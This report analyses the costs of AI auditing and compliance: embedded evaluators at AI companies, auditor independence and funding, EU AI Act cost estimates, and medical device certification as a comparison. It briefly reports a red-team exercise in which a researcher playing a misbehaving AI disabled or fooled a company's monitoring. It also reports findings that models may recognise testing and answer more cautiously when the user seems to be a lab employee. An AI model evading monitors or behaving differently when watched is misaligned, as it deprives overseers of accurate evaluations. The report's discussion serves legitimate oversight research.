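An audit's conclusions can also become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want deep periodic reviews of governance and other things that change slowly, extra reviews after a major release or incident, and automated monitoring of everything that changes quickly. Under that system, much of the cost of auditing would be ongoing.

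### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, are the closest thing yet to a continuous audit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that every frontier company should have them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early discussions with others. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the METR team's conclusions. However, the company can require the team to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*.

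OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and the interpretability company Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

The case for embedding evaluators is that testing a finished model comes too late and covers too little. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it, and that safety depends on the company's procedures as much as on the model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research adds that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development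 than the stage outside testers usually see. It has a stake in the argument because it is taking steps to become an embedded evaluator.

Direct evidence shows that inside access lets auditors find problems. A METR researcher who spent three weeks at Anthropic in early 2026, playing the part of a misbehaving AI, disabled or fooled its monitoring systems with modest effort. METR says the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. The exercise at OpenAI also found new weaknesses. Testing a finished model couldn't have revealed these flaws, because they were in the companies' own systems.

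Critics doubt that people in this position can stay independent. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes the law professor Lilian Edwards, who calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, expects evaluators who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff to become reluctant to criticise them. But Chiodo also thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents, which is hard to arrange without some of that closeness.

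Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that such ties would disqualify an accountant from auditing a company's books. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but those supervisors act for the government, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

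METR's record is a partial answer to this. It has published the weaknesses it found at both companies, and its October review of Anthropic's risk report was openly critical. But readers can't tell from published criticism which questions the evaluators left alone, and publishing it doesn't make METR's access more secure. Only a legal duty could do that. Under Illinois's yearly audit requirement, for instance, a developer can't choose to have no auditor.

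Redaction is a separate weakness. Amodei promised that Anthropic wouldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable, but Edwards expects decisions about redaction to be political and commercial. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's October assessment of AI research at the company, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know that something important is missing. By contrast, in its assessment of four companies earlier in the year, METR reported that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

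An embedded evaluator may also see a model behave more cautiously than it does with other users. Krywko describes experiments by the nonprofit lab Transluce in which models gave more cautious answers when the user appeared to be an employee of an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but an evaluator who works on the company's equipment could easily look like an employee to the model.

### Who pays

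METR accepts free computing credits from AI companies but no fees. Gyges objects that the credits are worth money, since the companies sell them. Donations can also raise doubts. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's recent funding through a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges acknowledges that METR has mostly cut its direct tie to Coefficient Giving. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators have also been attacked for their closeness to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk.

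The audited company pays Accenture's evaluators, which is a more conventional arrangement. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, more than 400 times what The Future Society allowed for external evaluation of one 10²⁶ model. The comparison is loose because the money is for building capacity, not for auditing a single model, and no law requires it. Still, forecasts based on legal requirements can badly underestimate what a leading developer chooses to spend. Anthropic's $1 billion is only about one-eightieth of the value of its share offering in November.

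When a developer pays its own auditor, the auditor has a conflict of interest, because being too strict may lose it the contract. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it could have other reasons to stay on good terms with developers. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic has acknowledged the problem and thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

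Brundage and colleagues also want to explore ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. In the meantime, they propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships, use standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and wait for a period before moving between an AI company and an audit firm. A separate body would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for financial auditors in the United States. All of these measures cost money, but the cost of supervision could be spread across every audit.

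### The shortage of auditors

METR had about 35 employees in August 2026. 金融界 reports that its founder, Beth Barnes, said METR could raise enough money to grow several times over but was limited by a lack of qualified people. The six METR employees at Anthropic are about a sixth of its staff. Teams of that size at six companies would take 36 people, which is more than METR's entire staff, and some of its staff work in management or operations.

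Six people may also be too few to audit one company. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because nobody can audit a role they don't understand. Gyges raises a similar concern about scale, because Anthropic employs thousands of people. One researcher's findings from three weeks of work suggest that a small team can still be useful. But a team of six has to choose what to examine, and a clean report from it would be little evidence about anything it left out.

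Laws could increase demand for auditors faster than supply. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes a proposal in Massachusetts that would give independent verifiers early access to models and the power to question developers. There aren't enough people with the right skills to staff such a system, and training them may take longer than many expect. AI companies want people with the same skills, which helps explain why a nonprofit offers half a million dollars a year. If the rules tighten before more auditors qualify, Accenture and other large consulting firms may take much of the work, because they can hire and train at scale. Whether they can audit as well as specialists is still unknown.

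### The December 2026 agreement

Demand for outside audits is about to rise. In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord on AI safety with the White House. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president presented it as a sign that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. On 3 December, the six companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will also form internal teams for the same purpose. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they aim to have a committee of independent board members review their compliance.

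These commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The published deadlines also don't specify how much access an auditor should have. A company could apparently meet the first deadline with a one-month evaluation, which The Future Society priced at about $100,000, or with a programme like Anthropic's at $200 million a year. With less than four weeks to sign a contract and few experienced auditors available, the cheaper option will be easier to arrange.

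## What compliance evidence costs downstream developers

A firm that builds a product on another company's model has much less to test than a frontier developer, but in the EU it may have more to write down. The AI Act treats software for ranking job applicants as high-risk, so a 50-person firm that sells it must assess the product's risks, check its data for errors and bias, write technical documentation, make the software keep logs, and give employers instructions. The firm must also make sure recruiters can overrule the ranking, and show that the product is accurate, robust and secure. It needs a quality management system, a conformity assessment before it sells the product, and a way to monitor the product afterwards.

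### The CEPS estimate

Most published estimates of compliance costs combine implementation and evidence costs, and most trace back to one study. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) wrote *Study to Support an Impact Assessment* for the European Commission, estimating what the planned rules would cost. The team came from CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and from two consultancies.

The first estimate covers the cost of meeting five requirements: training data, records, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness. The reference product cost €170,000 to develop. Multiplying standard task times from German government tables by a wage of €32 an hour gives €10,977 a year. Extra staff (a fifth of a full-time post), security testing and some bought-in data raise this to €29,277, or 17% of the development cost. Record-keeping and informing users, the clearest cases of paperwork,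 account for about 150 hours and €4,800 of that, roughly a sixth.

The second estimate covers the quality system and the conformity assessment, for a firm with 100 employees and one product.

| Item | New quality system | Existing quality system |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up or upgrading the quality system | €80,100–160,100 | €5,380 |
| Staff training | €1,600 | €1,070 |
| Outside audit of the quality system | €32,550–65,100 | €32,550–65,100 |
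| Information security system and its audit | €62,550 | €62,550 |
| Documents on the quality system | €3,200 | €3,200 |
| Documents on the product and outside review of them | €13,000–37,500 | €13,000–37,500 |
| Total one-off cost | €193,000–330,050 | €117,750–174,800 |
| Yearly audit and one full-time employee | €71,400 | €71,400 |

The original table's two column headings are swapped, so firms with a quality system appear to pay more. The totals include the documents and review for one product, so a second product would add €13,000 to €37,500, not another €193,000. Audits, reviews and documents make up about 42% of the cost of a new system. The rest pays for procedures, training and security, which may make the product safer even if no auditor checks them.

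These figures come from interviews with only one expert, Koen Cobbaert, a health software specialist at Philips, who described a small medical device company. Eleven people at a workshop then gave written feedback, and six of them judged the figures the most realistic available.

Some of the assumptions make the estimate too low. Most experts at the workshop thought €32 an hour was too little for AI specialists, and Renda and colleagues did not count the cost of the delay while a firm waits for its certificate. They also finished before the Commission published its proposal, so they left out the cost of a risk-management system, as Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues point out in *The AI Act*. But Renda and colleagues also assumed that an outside body would assess every high-risk product, which makes the estimate too high. Under the final law, most firms with products like the hiring tool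 can do the assessment themselves.

### The dispute over €400,000 and 17%

Later in 2021, Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* used the CEPS figures to argue against the proposal. It also claimed that a typical small or mid-sized firm would pay up to €400,000 for a high-risk system. Mueller worked at the Center for Data Innovation, part of a pro-industry American think tank.

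The €31 billion equals 17% of about €182 billion, the higher of the CEPS study's two market forecasts for EU spending on AI from 2021 to 2025. But the main duties apply only to high-risk systems, which Renda and colleagues assumed were 10% of the total. The 17% also assumes that a firm does none of the required work already. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) made both objections and called the €31 billion grossly exaggerated. With both corrections, the study's figures for the five years add up to about €2.4 billion, or €4.4 billion with conformity assessments.

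In an exchange reported by Tech Monitor, Mueller replied that the 10% figure was arbitrary and that sectors with high-risk uses made up as much as 35% of the European economy. CEPS had already answered the second point by explaining that the law covers particular uses within a sector, such as software that grades students, not all of education.

The 10% does look low for start-ups. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a 2026 study, used a language model and human reviewers to classify 628 German AI start-ups. Of the 559 it could classify, 25.4% had at least one high-risk use. The Commission had expected 5% to 15% of applications to be high-risk, which is a different measure, because a start-up with five products counts as high-risk if only one of them is. Even if 25% of all AI spending went to high-risk uses, the corrected compliance cost would be about €6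 billion, a fifth of Mueller's figure.

Mueller's €400,000 figure has a better basis than CEPS's reply suggests. CEPS guessed that Mueller had added the highest set-up cost, €330,000, to a year's maintenance, €71,400. Renda and colleagues had done the same calculation in their study and estimated that a firm with no quality system would spend €264,400 to €401,450 in the first year. But that estimate was for a firm with 100 employees, and Mueller mistakenly applied it to firms with up to 50. For a firm with 50 employees, the study gives €216,000 to €319,000.

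The more important disagreement is over how many firms would have to set up a quality system from scratch. A Commission official told Tech Monitor that this would be a "truly exceptional case", because most of the firms concerned already came under product safety law and had such systems. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff said the impact assessment left out the cost for this reason, and including it would be "misleading".

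That is plausible for a company that makes lifts or medical scanners, but much less so for a start-up selling hiring software, because product safety law has never required such a firm to have a quality system. Renda and colleagues themselves expected small firms to be less likely to have one, but neither side had counted how many firms did.

The total could depend heavily on how many firms have to set up their first quality system. To estimate costs for the whole economy, Renda and colleagues assumed that every product would go through a cheaper examination costing €16,800 to €23,000, although experts had told them that outside bodies rarely or never examine software this way. Their forecast implies about 39,000 high-risk systems of the reference size in 2025. If a tenth of those came from separate firms that each had to spend €193,000 on a first quality system, that year's total would rise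 by about €700 million, or nearly half.

### Newer prices and surveys

The high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027, so newer figures are still mostly forecasts. The firmest figures are the prices assessors have begun to publish. BSI's *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025) lists €2,390 a day for assessing a quality system, compared with the €1,550 assumed in the CEPS study. Reviewing technical documents costs €4,356 a day for at least three days, for a minimum of €13,068, compared with €3,000 to €7,500 in the study. BSI also charges an application fee of at least €6,535 and a yearly fee of at least €2,720, and gives smaller firms discounts of 10% to 20%.

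The CEPS study's low estimate allows 21 days to audit the quality system of a 100-person firm. At BSI's prices, with the 10% discount for medium-sized firms, that audit, the shortest document review and the two fees would cost about €65,000, compared with €35,550 in the study. General inflation explains some of the gap. But BSI sets the number of days for each client, and a 13-day audit would cost less than the study's lowest figure. BSI was still waiting for official designation when it published its prices, so it couldn't yet sell these assessments.

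In a project by the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) studied the technical standards that will spell out the Act's requirements. According to a summary, *Making digital regulation work*, they interviewed 23 AI providers and estimated that complying through these standards would cost smaller firms about €200,000 a year or more, almost three times the €71,400 in the CEPS study. Implementing a single standard could take 6 to 12 months, and about 35 were planned.

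The companies interviewed would benefit from lighter rules, and they were predicting costs rather than reporting what they had spent. Kilian is on the association's board and also runs a company that tests AI systems, so he has an interest in both lighter and stricter rules. The estimate is still useful as a warning that the one employee at €32 an hour assumed in the study may not be enough.

Industry groups have combined the old and new figures in ways that neither supports. Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), director of the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, writes in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* that a 50-person firm making AI for machinery or medical devices faces initial costs of €320,000 to €600,000, then up to €150,000 a year. The €320,000 figure is the CEPS study's highest estimate for a firm with no quality system. Yet the article argues that these manufacturers already follow some of the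 world's strictest safety rules, so many of them should already have a quality system. For firms that do, the study estimates €159,000 to €202,000.

A footnote attributes the €600,000 to the German study and lists €300,000 in annual operating costs, more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for personnel. These add up to about €600,000, but certification and personnel together come to about €300,000, the same as the annual operating costs, so the total may include the same money twice.

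Surveys haven't provided an independent check on the CEPS figures. According to ActuIA, half the start-ups in Liebl and Klein's *AI Act Impact Survey*, an earlier appliedAI survey, expected to spend between €160,000 and €330,000. That range is so close to the CEPS figures that the answers may partly reflect them. The 2026 appliedAI study repeats the CEPS estimate for a company with 50 employees.

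Pellegrino and colleagues show that the 17% figure can be badly misleading when applied to a single company. They modelled a 150-person AI provider with €23.2 million in revenue. Treating all its revenue as high-risk AI gave a cost of almost €4 million a year, equivalent to 71 full-time staff. Using only its research and development budget gave €611,000. A third method, which added up software subscriptions, compliance work and an assessment, gave €301,200. Even this lowest estimate includes €71,400 for quality-system software, although the CEPS study used that figure for the cost of an employee and a yearly audit.

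### Savings from the Digital Omnibus

In *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (2025), the European Commission promised that its whole digital package, which also changes the rules on data and cybersecurity, would cut administrative costs by up to €5 billion by 2029. The German AI Association (2026) nevertheless cited the €5 billion as a measure of the burden that the AI Act places on smaller firms.

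Eunews (2025) reports that the Commission expected savings of at least €225 million a year from measures for smaller companies, including simpler technical documentation. The CEPS study allowed at most €30,000 per product for product documents. At that cost, firms would have to save the entire amount on 7,500 products a year to reach €225 million, or half the amount on 15,000 products. This is possible if there are very many high-risk products, but that is hard to reconcile with the Commission's earlier view that few systems would be high-risk.

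Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains that the proposal changed timing and procedure but left the main duties for high-risk systems in place. A small firm may therefore fill in a shorter form but still have to do the tests that the form covers.

### California's estimate for risk assessments

California's draft privacy rules would require businesses to assess the risks of certain uses of personal data, including automated decisions about jobs, housing and credit. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) describes the state's published estimate of the cost. After talking to people in industry, the state's economists assumed that a first assessment takes 120 hours. They averaged the hourly wages of office staff ($25.91), compliance officers ($42.67) and lawyers ($100.61) to get $56.40, so each business would spend $6,768.

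The economists didn't know how many of the 52,326 businesses under the state's privacy law would need an assessment, so they tried 25%, 50% and 100%. The first-year total ranges from $89 million to $354 million depending on that share alone. Rinehart points out that many small firms would hire consultants, at about $148 an hour.

| Businesses that need an assessment | At $56.40 an hour | At $148 an hour |
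|---|---|---|
| 25% (13,082) | $89 million | $232 million |
| 50% (26,163) | $177 million | $465 million |
| 100% (52,326) | $354 million | $929 million |

The highest total is more than ten times the lowest, even though every figure in the table is based on 120 hours. Using a simple average of wages also implies that lawyers do a third of the work. If they did two-thirds, the average wage would be about $78.50 and the official totals would rise by 39%.

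Rinehart asked three AI chatbots to estimate the hours. Two gave 400 to 580, and the third gave 90 to 250. The chatbots have never filled in the form, so their guesses are weak evidence that the official figure is too low. A federal review that Rinehart cites is better evidence that official paperwork estimates are unreliable. It found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

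The 120 hours are close to the 150 hours that Renda and colleagues estimated for one product's technical file. By either estimate, a single document costs several thousand dollars or euros. The six-figure sums in Europe come from company-wide systems and outside audits.

### A 50-person firm with one product

To adapt the CEPS figures to a smaller firm, Renda and colleagues treated half of most set-up and audit costs as fixed and scaled the other half with staff numbers. A firm with 50 employees therefore pays about 75% as much for those items as a firm with 100. It pays the full cost of the yearly audit and the full-time employee.

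The table below uses Renda and colleagues' method with two changes. It adds a self-assessment version, which removes all outside audits and reviews. It also leaves out the €62,400 cost of a full-time employee for firms that already have a quality system. Renda and colleagues wrote that such firms would have this person anyway, but included the cost in their totals. Without it, their estimate for a firm with an existing system falls from between €159,000 and €202,000 to between €97,000 and €140,000.

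| 50-person firm, one high-risk product | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| New quality system, outside assessment | €216,000–319,000 | €71,400 |
| New quality system, self-assessment | €156,000–231,000 | €62,400 |
| Existing quality system, outside assessment | €97,000–140,000 | €9,000 |
| Existing quality system, self-assessment | €37,000–52,000 | Little extra |

The hiring-software firm can normally assess itself, so without a quality system it would pay €156,000 to €231,000 in the first year. At the study's wage, that would pay for between two and a half and four full-time employees. If the firm already had a quality system, it would pay about a quarter as much, a bigger difference than needing an outside auditor would make.

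Meeting the five requirements adds as much as €29,277 a year to every row of the table for a product that cost €170,000 to develop, though some of the documentation overlaps. The study scales this figure with development cost, so a product that cost €1 million would add about €172,000 a year. That is probably an overestimate, because a product that cost six times as much to develop doesn't need six times as many instructions.

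Wages matter most in later years. If the full-time employee costs €64 an hour instead of €32, the yearly bill for a firm with a new system and outside audits rises from €71,400 to €133,800. That is close to Bonefeld-Dahl's maximum of €150,000, so the industry's claim about yearly costs is easier to defend than its claim about the first year.

### What the firm can reuse from its model supplier

Many firms that build on someone else's model will avoid these costs. Among 111 German start-ups working with generative AI, the appliedAI Institute for Europe classed only 12% as high-risk. Another 59% had lighter duties, such as telling users that they are talking to a machine.

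A firm that does have a high-risk product can reuse some of its supplier's evidence. The AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to give downstream developers technical information, so the hiring-software firm can copy the description of the model and its known limits into its own file. If the firm uses the model unchanged, the supplier holds the training data and the records about it. If the firm retrains the model on its own data, Renda and colleagues expected an assessor to examine both the supplier's data and the firm's. They also thought a certificate for the supplier's model would make the firm's documents more credible but save it very little work.

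A model supplier's test results may show that the model refuses to help with hacking, but not whether a hiring product built on it marks down applicants who took a career break. The firm that built the product wrote the instructions to the model, chose the hiring criteria and designed the screen that recruiters see, so only that firm can test how these work together. Who must prove what is partly unsettled. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) listed forthcoming guidelines on how responsibility is divided between suppliers and their customers, and on which changes to a system count as substantial.

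A fairness test can cost thousands of euros in staff time. To have an 80% chance of detecting that its product shortlists 50% of qualified applicants from one group but only 45% from another, the firm needs about 1,600 applications from each group. If a recruiter takes ten minutes to judge whether each applicant is qualified, the work takes 533 hours and costs about €17,000 at €32 an hour. By comparison, Renda and colleagues allowed about 180 hours of in-house work a year, plus outside security testing, for accuracy, robustness and security together.

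Running the product on those 3,200 applications costs only $48, at 5,000 tokens each and $3 per million tokens. When the supplier updates its model, the firm can repeat the test for about the same price, as long as the recruiter's judgements still fit the jobs on offer.

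## What certification costs in medical devices

For decades, makers of medical devices have had to prove their products safe, so there are records of what the proof costs and which products later failed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) divides devices into three classes by risk. Low-risk devices such as tongue depressors usually need no review before sale. Moderate-risk devices such as powered wheelchairs usually need 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the law. High-risk devices such as pacemakers usually need premarket approval.

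To get 510(k) clearance, a maker has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, known as the predicate. Laboratory tests and a description are often enough. Premarket approval requires reasonable assurance that the device itself is safe and effective, which usually takes a clinical trial. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) reports that 28,246 devices came to market with 510(k) clearance between 2008 and 2017, and only 310 with premarket approval.

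### Fees and total costs in the United States

For the year starting 1 October 2026, the FDA charges $28,653 to review a 510(k) application and $636,732 to review a premarket approval application, according to its *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)*. Small businesses pay a quarter of these fees. Most makers also pay $13,785 a year to register each site.

The FDA's fee is a small part of what certification costs. Makower, Meer and Denend (2010), in *FDA Impact on U.S. Medical Technology Innovation*, surveyed 204 American device companies. Bringing a 510(k) product from concept to clearance cost an average of $31 million, including $24 million on FDA-linked stages. For premarket approval, the average was $94 million, including $75 million on those stages. Today's fees would be about 0.1% of the FDA-linked spending for a 510(k) product and 0.8% for premarket approval.

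| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application fee, year from October 2026 | $28,653 | $636,732 | Official |
| Average time from application to decision, fiscal year 2009 | 98 days | 284 days | Official |
| Average time reported by makers | 10 months from first filing | 54 months from first contact | Industry survey |
| Spending on FDA-linked stages | $24 million | $75 million | Industry survey |
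| Total cost from concept to market | $31 million | $94 million | Industry survey |

Makower was a venture capitalist and ran a device company at the time. Trade bodies for device makers and venture capital firms supported the survey and recruited most of the respondents. The respondents were mainly start-ups, with a median of 33 employees. About 20% of the targeted companies took part. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers checked the calculations but not the method.

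At a Democratic congressman's request, the editors of three leading medical journals reviewed this survey and a similar study and judged the work unfit for a peer-reviewed journal (CenterWatch's *Editors* (2011)). The FDA objected that some respondents had never had a product evaluated. It also said that comparing its review times with Europe's was "apples to oranges", because companies approach the FDA earlier in development (FDAnews' *FDA Slams Study That Accuses It of Stifling Device Innovation* (2010)). Makower replied that a 20% response rate was reasonable and that the critics had brought no data of their own. In a later academic review, *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, Kramer, Xu and Kesselheim (2012) also judged this and other industry surveys poorly done.

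A bigger problem for estimating evidence cost is that the totals include other spending. Makower and colleagues asked firms how many months each stage took and how much they spent per month, so the totals appear to include everything a firm spent in that time, from rent to engineers' pay. They also include trials, which firms use both to convince the FDA and to find out whether a device works. The cost of the evidence alone is lower, by an unknown amount.

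The 510(k) figure is also far from typical. Makower and colleagues acknowledged that the responding firms were probably working on innovative products that needed clinical data. The application stage lasted ten months on average and cost these firms a little over $520,000 a month, or about $5.2 million. They therefore spent most of the $24 million on other stages, such as trials, and a maker that needs no trial would avoid much of that cost. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, still gives $24 million as the average cost of this route. An ordinary 510(k) device probably costs much less, so the gap between the two routes could be wider than the survey's $51 million.

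### The incentive to resemble an older device

A maker can avoid most of this cost by keeping a new product close to an old one. Suppose a novel design would earn $40 million more than a close variant of an existing device, but only the novel design needs premarket approval, which adds $51 million in costs. The variant is then more profitable, even if the novel design would treat patients better. The variant would also reach the market sooner. Ariel Stern of Harvard Business School found that even among devices that need the same kind of approval, the first of its kind spends about 34% longer in review than the first to follow it (Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*).

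About 99% of the devices that Dubin and colleagues counted took the cheaper route. Most devices are less dangerous than a pacemaker, so this share doesn't prove that makers design products to qualify for that route. Rogers provides better evidence by comparing device types that the FDA moved into a lower risk class with similar types that it didn't move. After a move from the high-risk to the moderate-risk class, patent filings and FDA submissions rose by 140% to 315%. The new patents also received more citations, so the extra work wasn't just trivial variations on existing devices.

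The percentages are large partly because the starting numbers were small. Fiedler's *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, which discusses an earlier version of the study, gives a rise of 2.3 new devices a year from a base of 0.5. Still, makers clearly developed more devices of a given type when evidence for that type became cheaper.

Small changes can also add up. If device B is equivalent to A, C to B, and D to C, then D may differ greatly from A without anyone having run a trial on it. This is called *predicate creep*. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* explains that it has let makers clear heavily altered and even novel devices as equivalent to established ones. Equivalence shows only that a device adds no new hazards and works at least as well as its predicate, so if the predicate is dangerous, the new device can be dangerous in the same way.

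*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023), a study in *JAMA*, reports that makers can legally cite a predicate that has had the most serious kind of recall, where death or serious harm is likely. It found that devices with such a predicate were 6.4 times as likely as matched devices to later have the same kind of recall. Resemblance to a device with a good record can still be useful evidence. In another study, which MedTech Dive reported alongside this one, devices with older predicates were less likely to be recalled.

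### Recalls and safety by route

Dubin and colleagues found that devices with premarket approval had 2.7 times the recall risk of devices that took the cheaper 510(k) route, after accounting for the number of devices and their time on the market. Their risk of one of the most serious recalls was 7.3 times as high. Their chance of any recall within nine years was 32%, compared with 13% for 510(k) devices. About 97% of the recalls in the study involved 510(k) devices, because nearly all devices take that route.

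This doesn't mean that trials make devices less safe. The FDA generally requires premarket approval for the devices that do the most harm when they fail, and it more often requires studies of them after approval. Researchers have to compare equally risky devices to learn what the extra evidence achieves, as Rogers did. Rogers found a slight, statistically insignificant rise in serious adverse events after devices moved from the high-risk to the moderate-risk class. Serious adverse events fell significantly after products such as ventilator tubing moved from the moderate-risk to the low-risk class.

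Rogers offers two explanations. Makers of devices in the low-risk class can no longer defend themselves in court by pointing to FDA clearance, so they have more reason to prevent injuries. Lighter review is also safer for mature devices, because engineers already know how they fail and have written standards to prevent those failures.

More expensive evidence can still be weak. Kramer and colleagues describe a review of 123 studies that supported premarket approval of heart devices between 2000 and 2007. Only 27% assigned treatments at random. In 88% of cases, the main outcome was a substitute for what matters to patients, such as whether a surgeon implanted a lead successfully rather than whether the patient lived longer.

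*Premarket Clinical Evidence Strength and Recalls of High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices* (Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues, 2026) followed 193 devices that received premarket approval between 2014 and 2023. About 35% later had a serious recall (Craven, 2026, *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*). Most of the recalls had causes that predated approval, often in the design, but they came a median of 2.6 years after it, while the main trials typically lasted six to nine months. The study found few links between the evidence before approval and later recalls, though trial design was an exception. A third of the devices tested without a control group had a recall of the most serious kind, compared with 6% of those tested against a concurrent control group.

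### Europe's Medical Device Regulation

The EU has sharply raised the evidence it demands, creating something close to a natural experiment. Under its old rules, private assessors called notified bodies could approve a high-risk device after fairly limited testing. Companies surveyed by Makower and colleagues said approval took 11 months on average. Kramer and colleagues describe seven devices that the FDA rejected between 2002 and 2007, five of which had European approval. The reasons for rejection included flawed trials and missing data.

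Makower and colleagues wrote that no information suggested Europe's speed in approving devices had made patients less safe, but little information was available. When researchers asked the makers of devices recalled in Britain for their pre-approval safety data, only 2% provided it.

The Medical Device Regulation, which took effect in 2021, brought stricter requirements and much more documentation. The notified bodies couldn't keep up, so the EU has extended the transition periods several times (A&O Shearman's *Medical devices*). AI auditing could easily run into the same problem, since qualified auditors are already scarce. Repeated extensions penalise firms that paid for certification early, because their slower competitors can keep selling without it.

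*The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) describes higher approval costs and longer reviews under the regulation, but doesn't put a figure on either. Prices are hard to compare over time because notified bodies set their own fees. The proposed reform would make fee structures clearer. Manufacturers have also reported cancelling or delaying new products and withdrawing existing ones from the EU, especially devices for rare conditions. Some say they are considering leaving the EU market.

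Companies that report withdrawals have an interest in lighter rules. Their reports don't show how many of the withdrawn products were good but sold too little to justify a new certificate, and how many couldn't meet a reasonable standard of evidence. Cobbaert works for Philips and was also the only expert interviewed for the CEPS study's quality-system figures. But the European Commission, which proposed the regulation, similarly found in its own evaluation that the problems limit patients' access to new technology and make the EU less competitive.

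The benefits are harder to measure. Many older devices have stayed on sale under their old certificates because of the extensions, so even a clear fall in injuries would be difficult to attribute to the new rules.

In December 2025, the European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025) set out to reduce the burden. The Commission expects savings of €3.3 billion a year, of which €2.4 billion is administrative (EU Reporter's *EU moves to fix failing medical and in vitro device rules* (2025)). If the Commission's forecast for its own proposal is roughly right, most of the avoidable cost comes from paperwork and procedure rather than from making devices safer.

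Some of the savings would come from accepting less evidence. *How to Make Medical Device Registry Data Fit for Purpose* warns that makers of high-risk implants could rely more on data from similar devices, so some new implants might reach patients with no clinical evidence of their own. That would give Europe more of the problem that critics see in the 510(k) route. Germany's TÜV-Verband also warns of safety gaps from fewer independent checks (*Medizinprodukte*), but it represents testing organisations that sell such checks. The European Parliament's health committee has kept most of the proposal (RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*), and the full Parliament scheduled a vote for December 2026 (Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026)).

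### AI-enabled devices and advance approval of changes

By August 2024, the FDA had authorised 903 devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them in radiology. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 43 of the 903 had been recalled.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Devices with a recall |
|---|---|---|
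| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Devices without a study had three times the recall rate of those with one, but other differences between the two groups probably explain much of the gap. Using a statistical model, Ren and colleagues estimate that a typical radiology device combining software and hardware has a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a study and 3.7% with one, and the margins of error overlap heavily. The most common problem among recalled devices was how people used them, which a test of the software alone could easily miss.

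AI software also changes more often than most devices, and a significant change to a 510(k) device requires a new clearance. A maker that released such a change every three months would pay about $115,000 a year in fees alone. If each review took 98 days, the 2009 average, the FDA would still be reviewing each update when the next one was ready.

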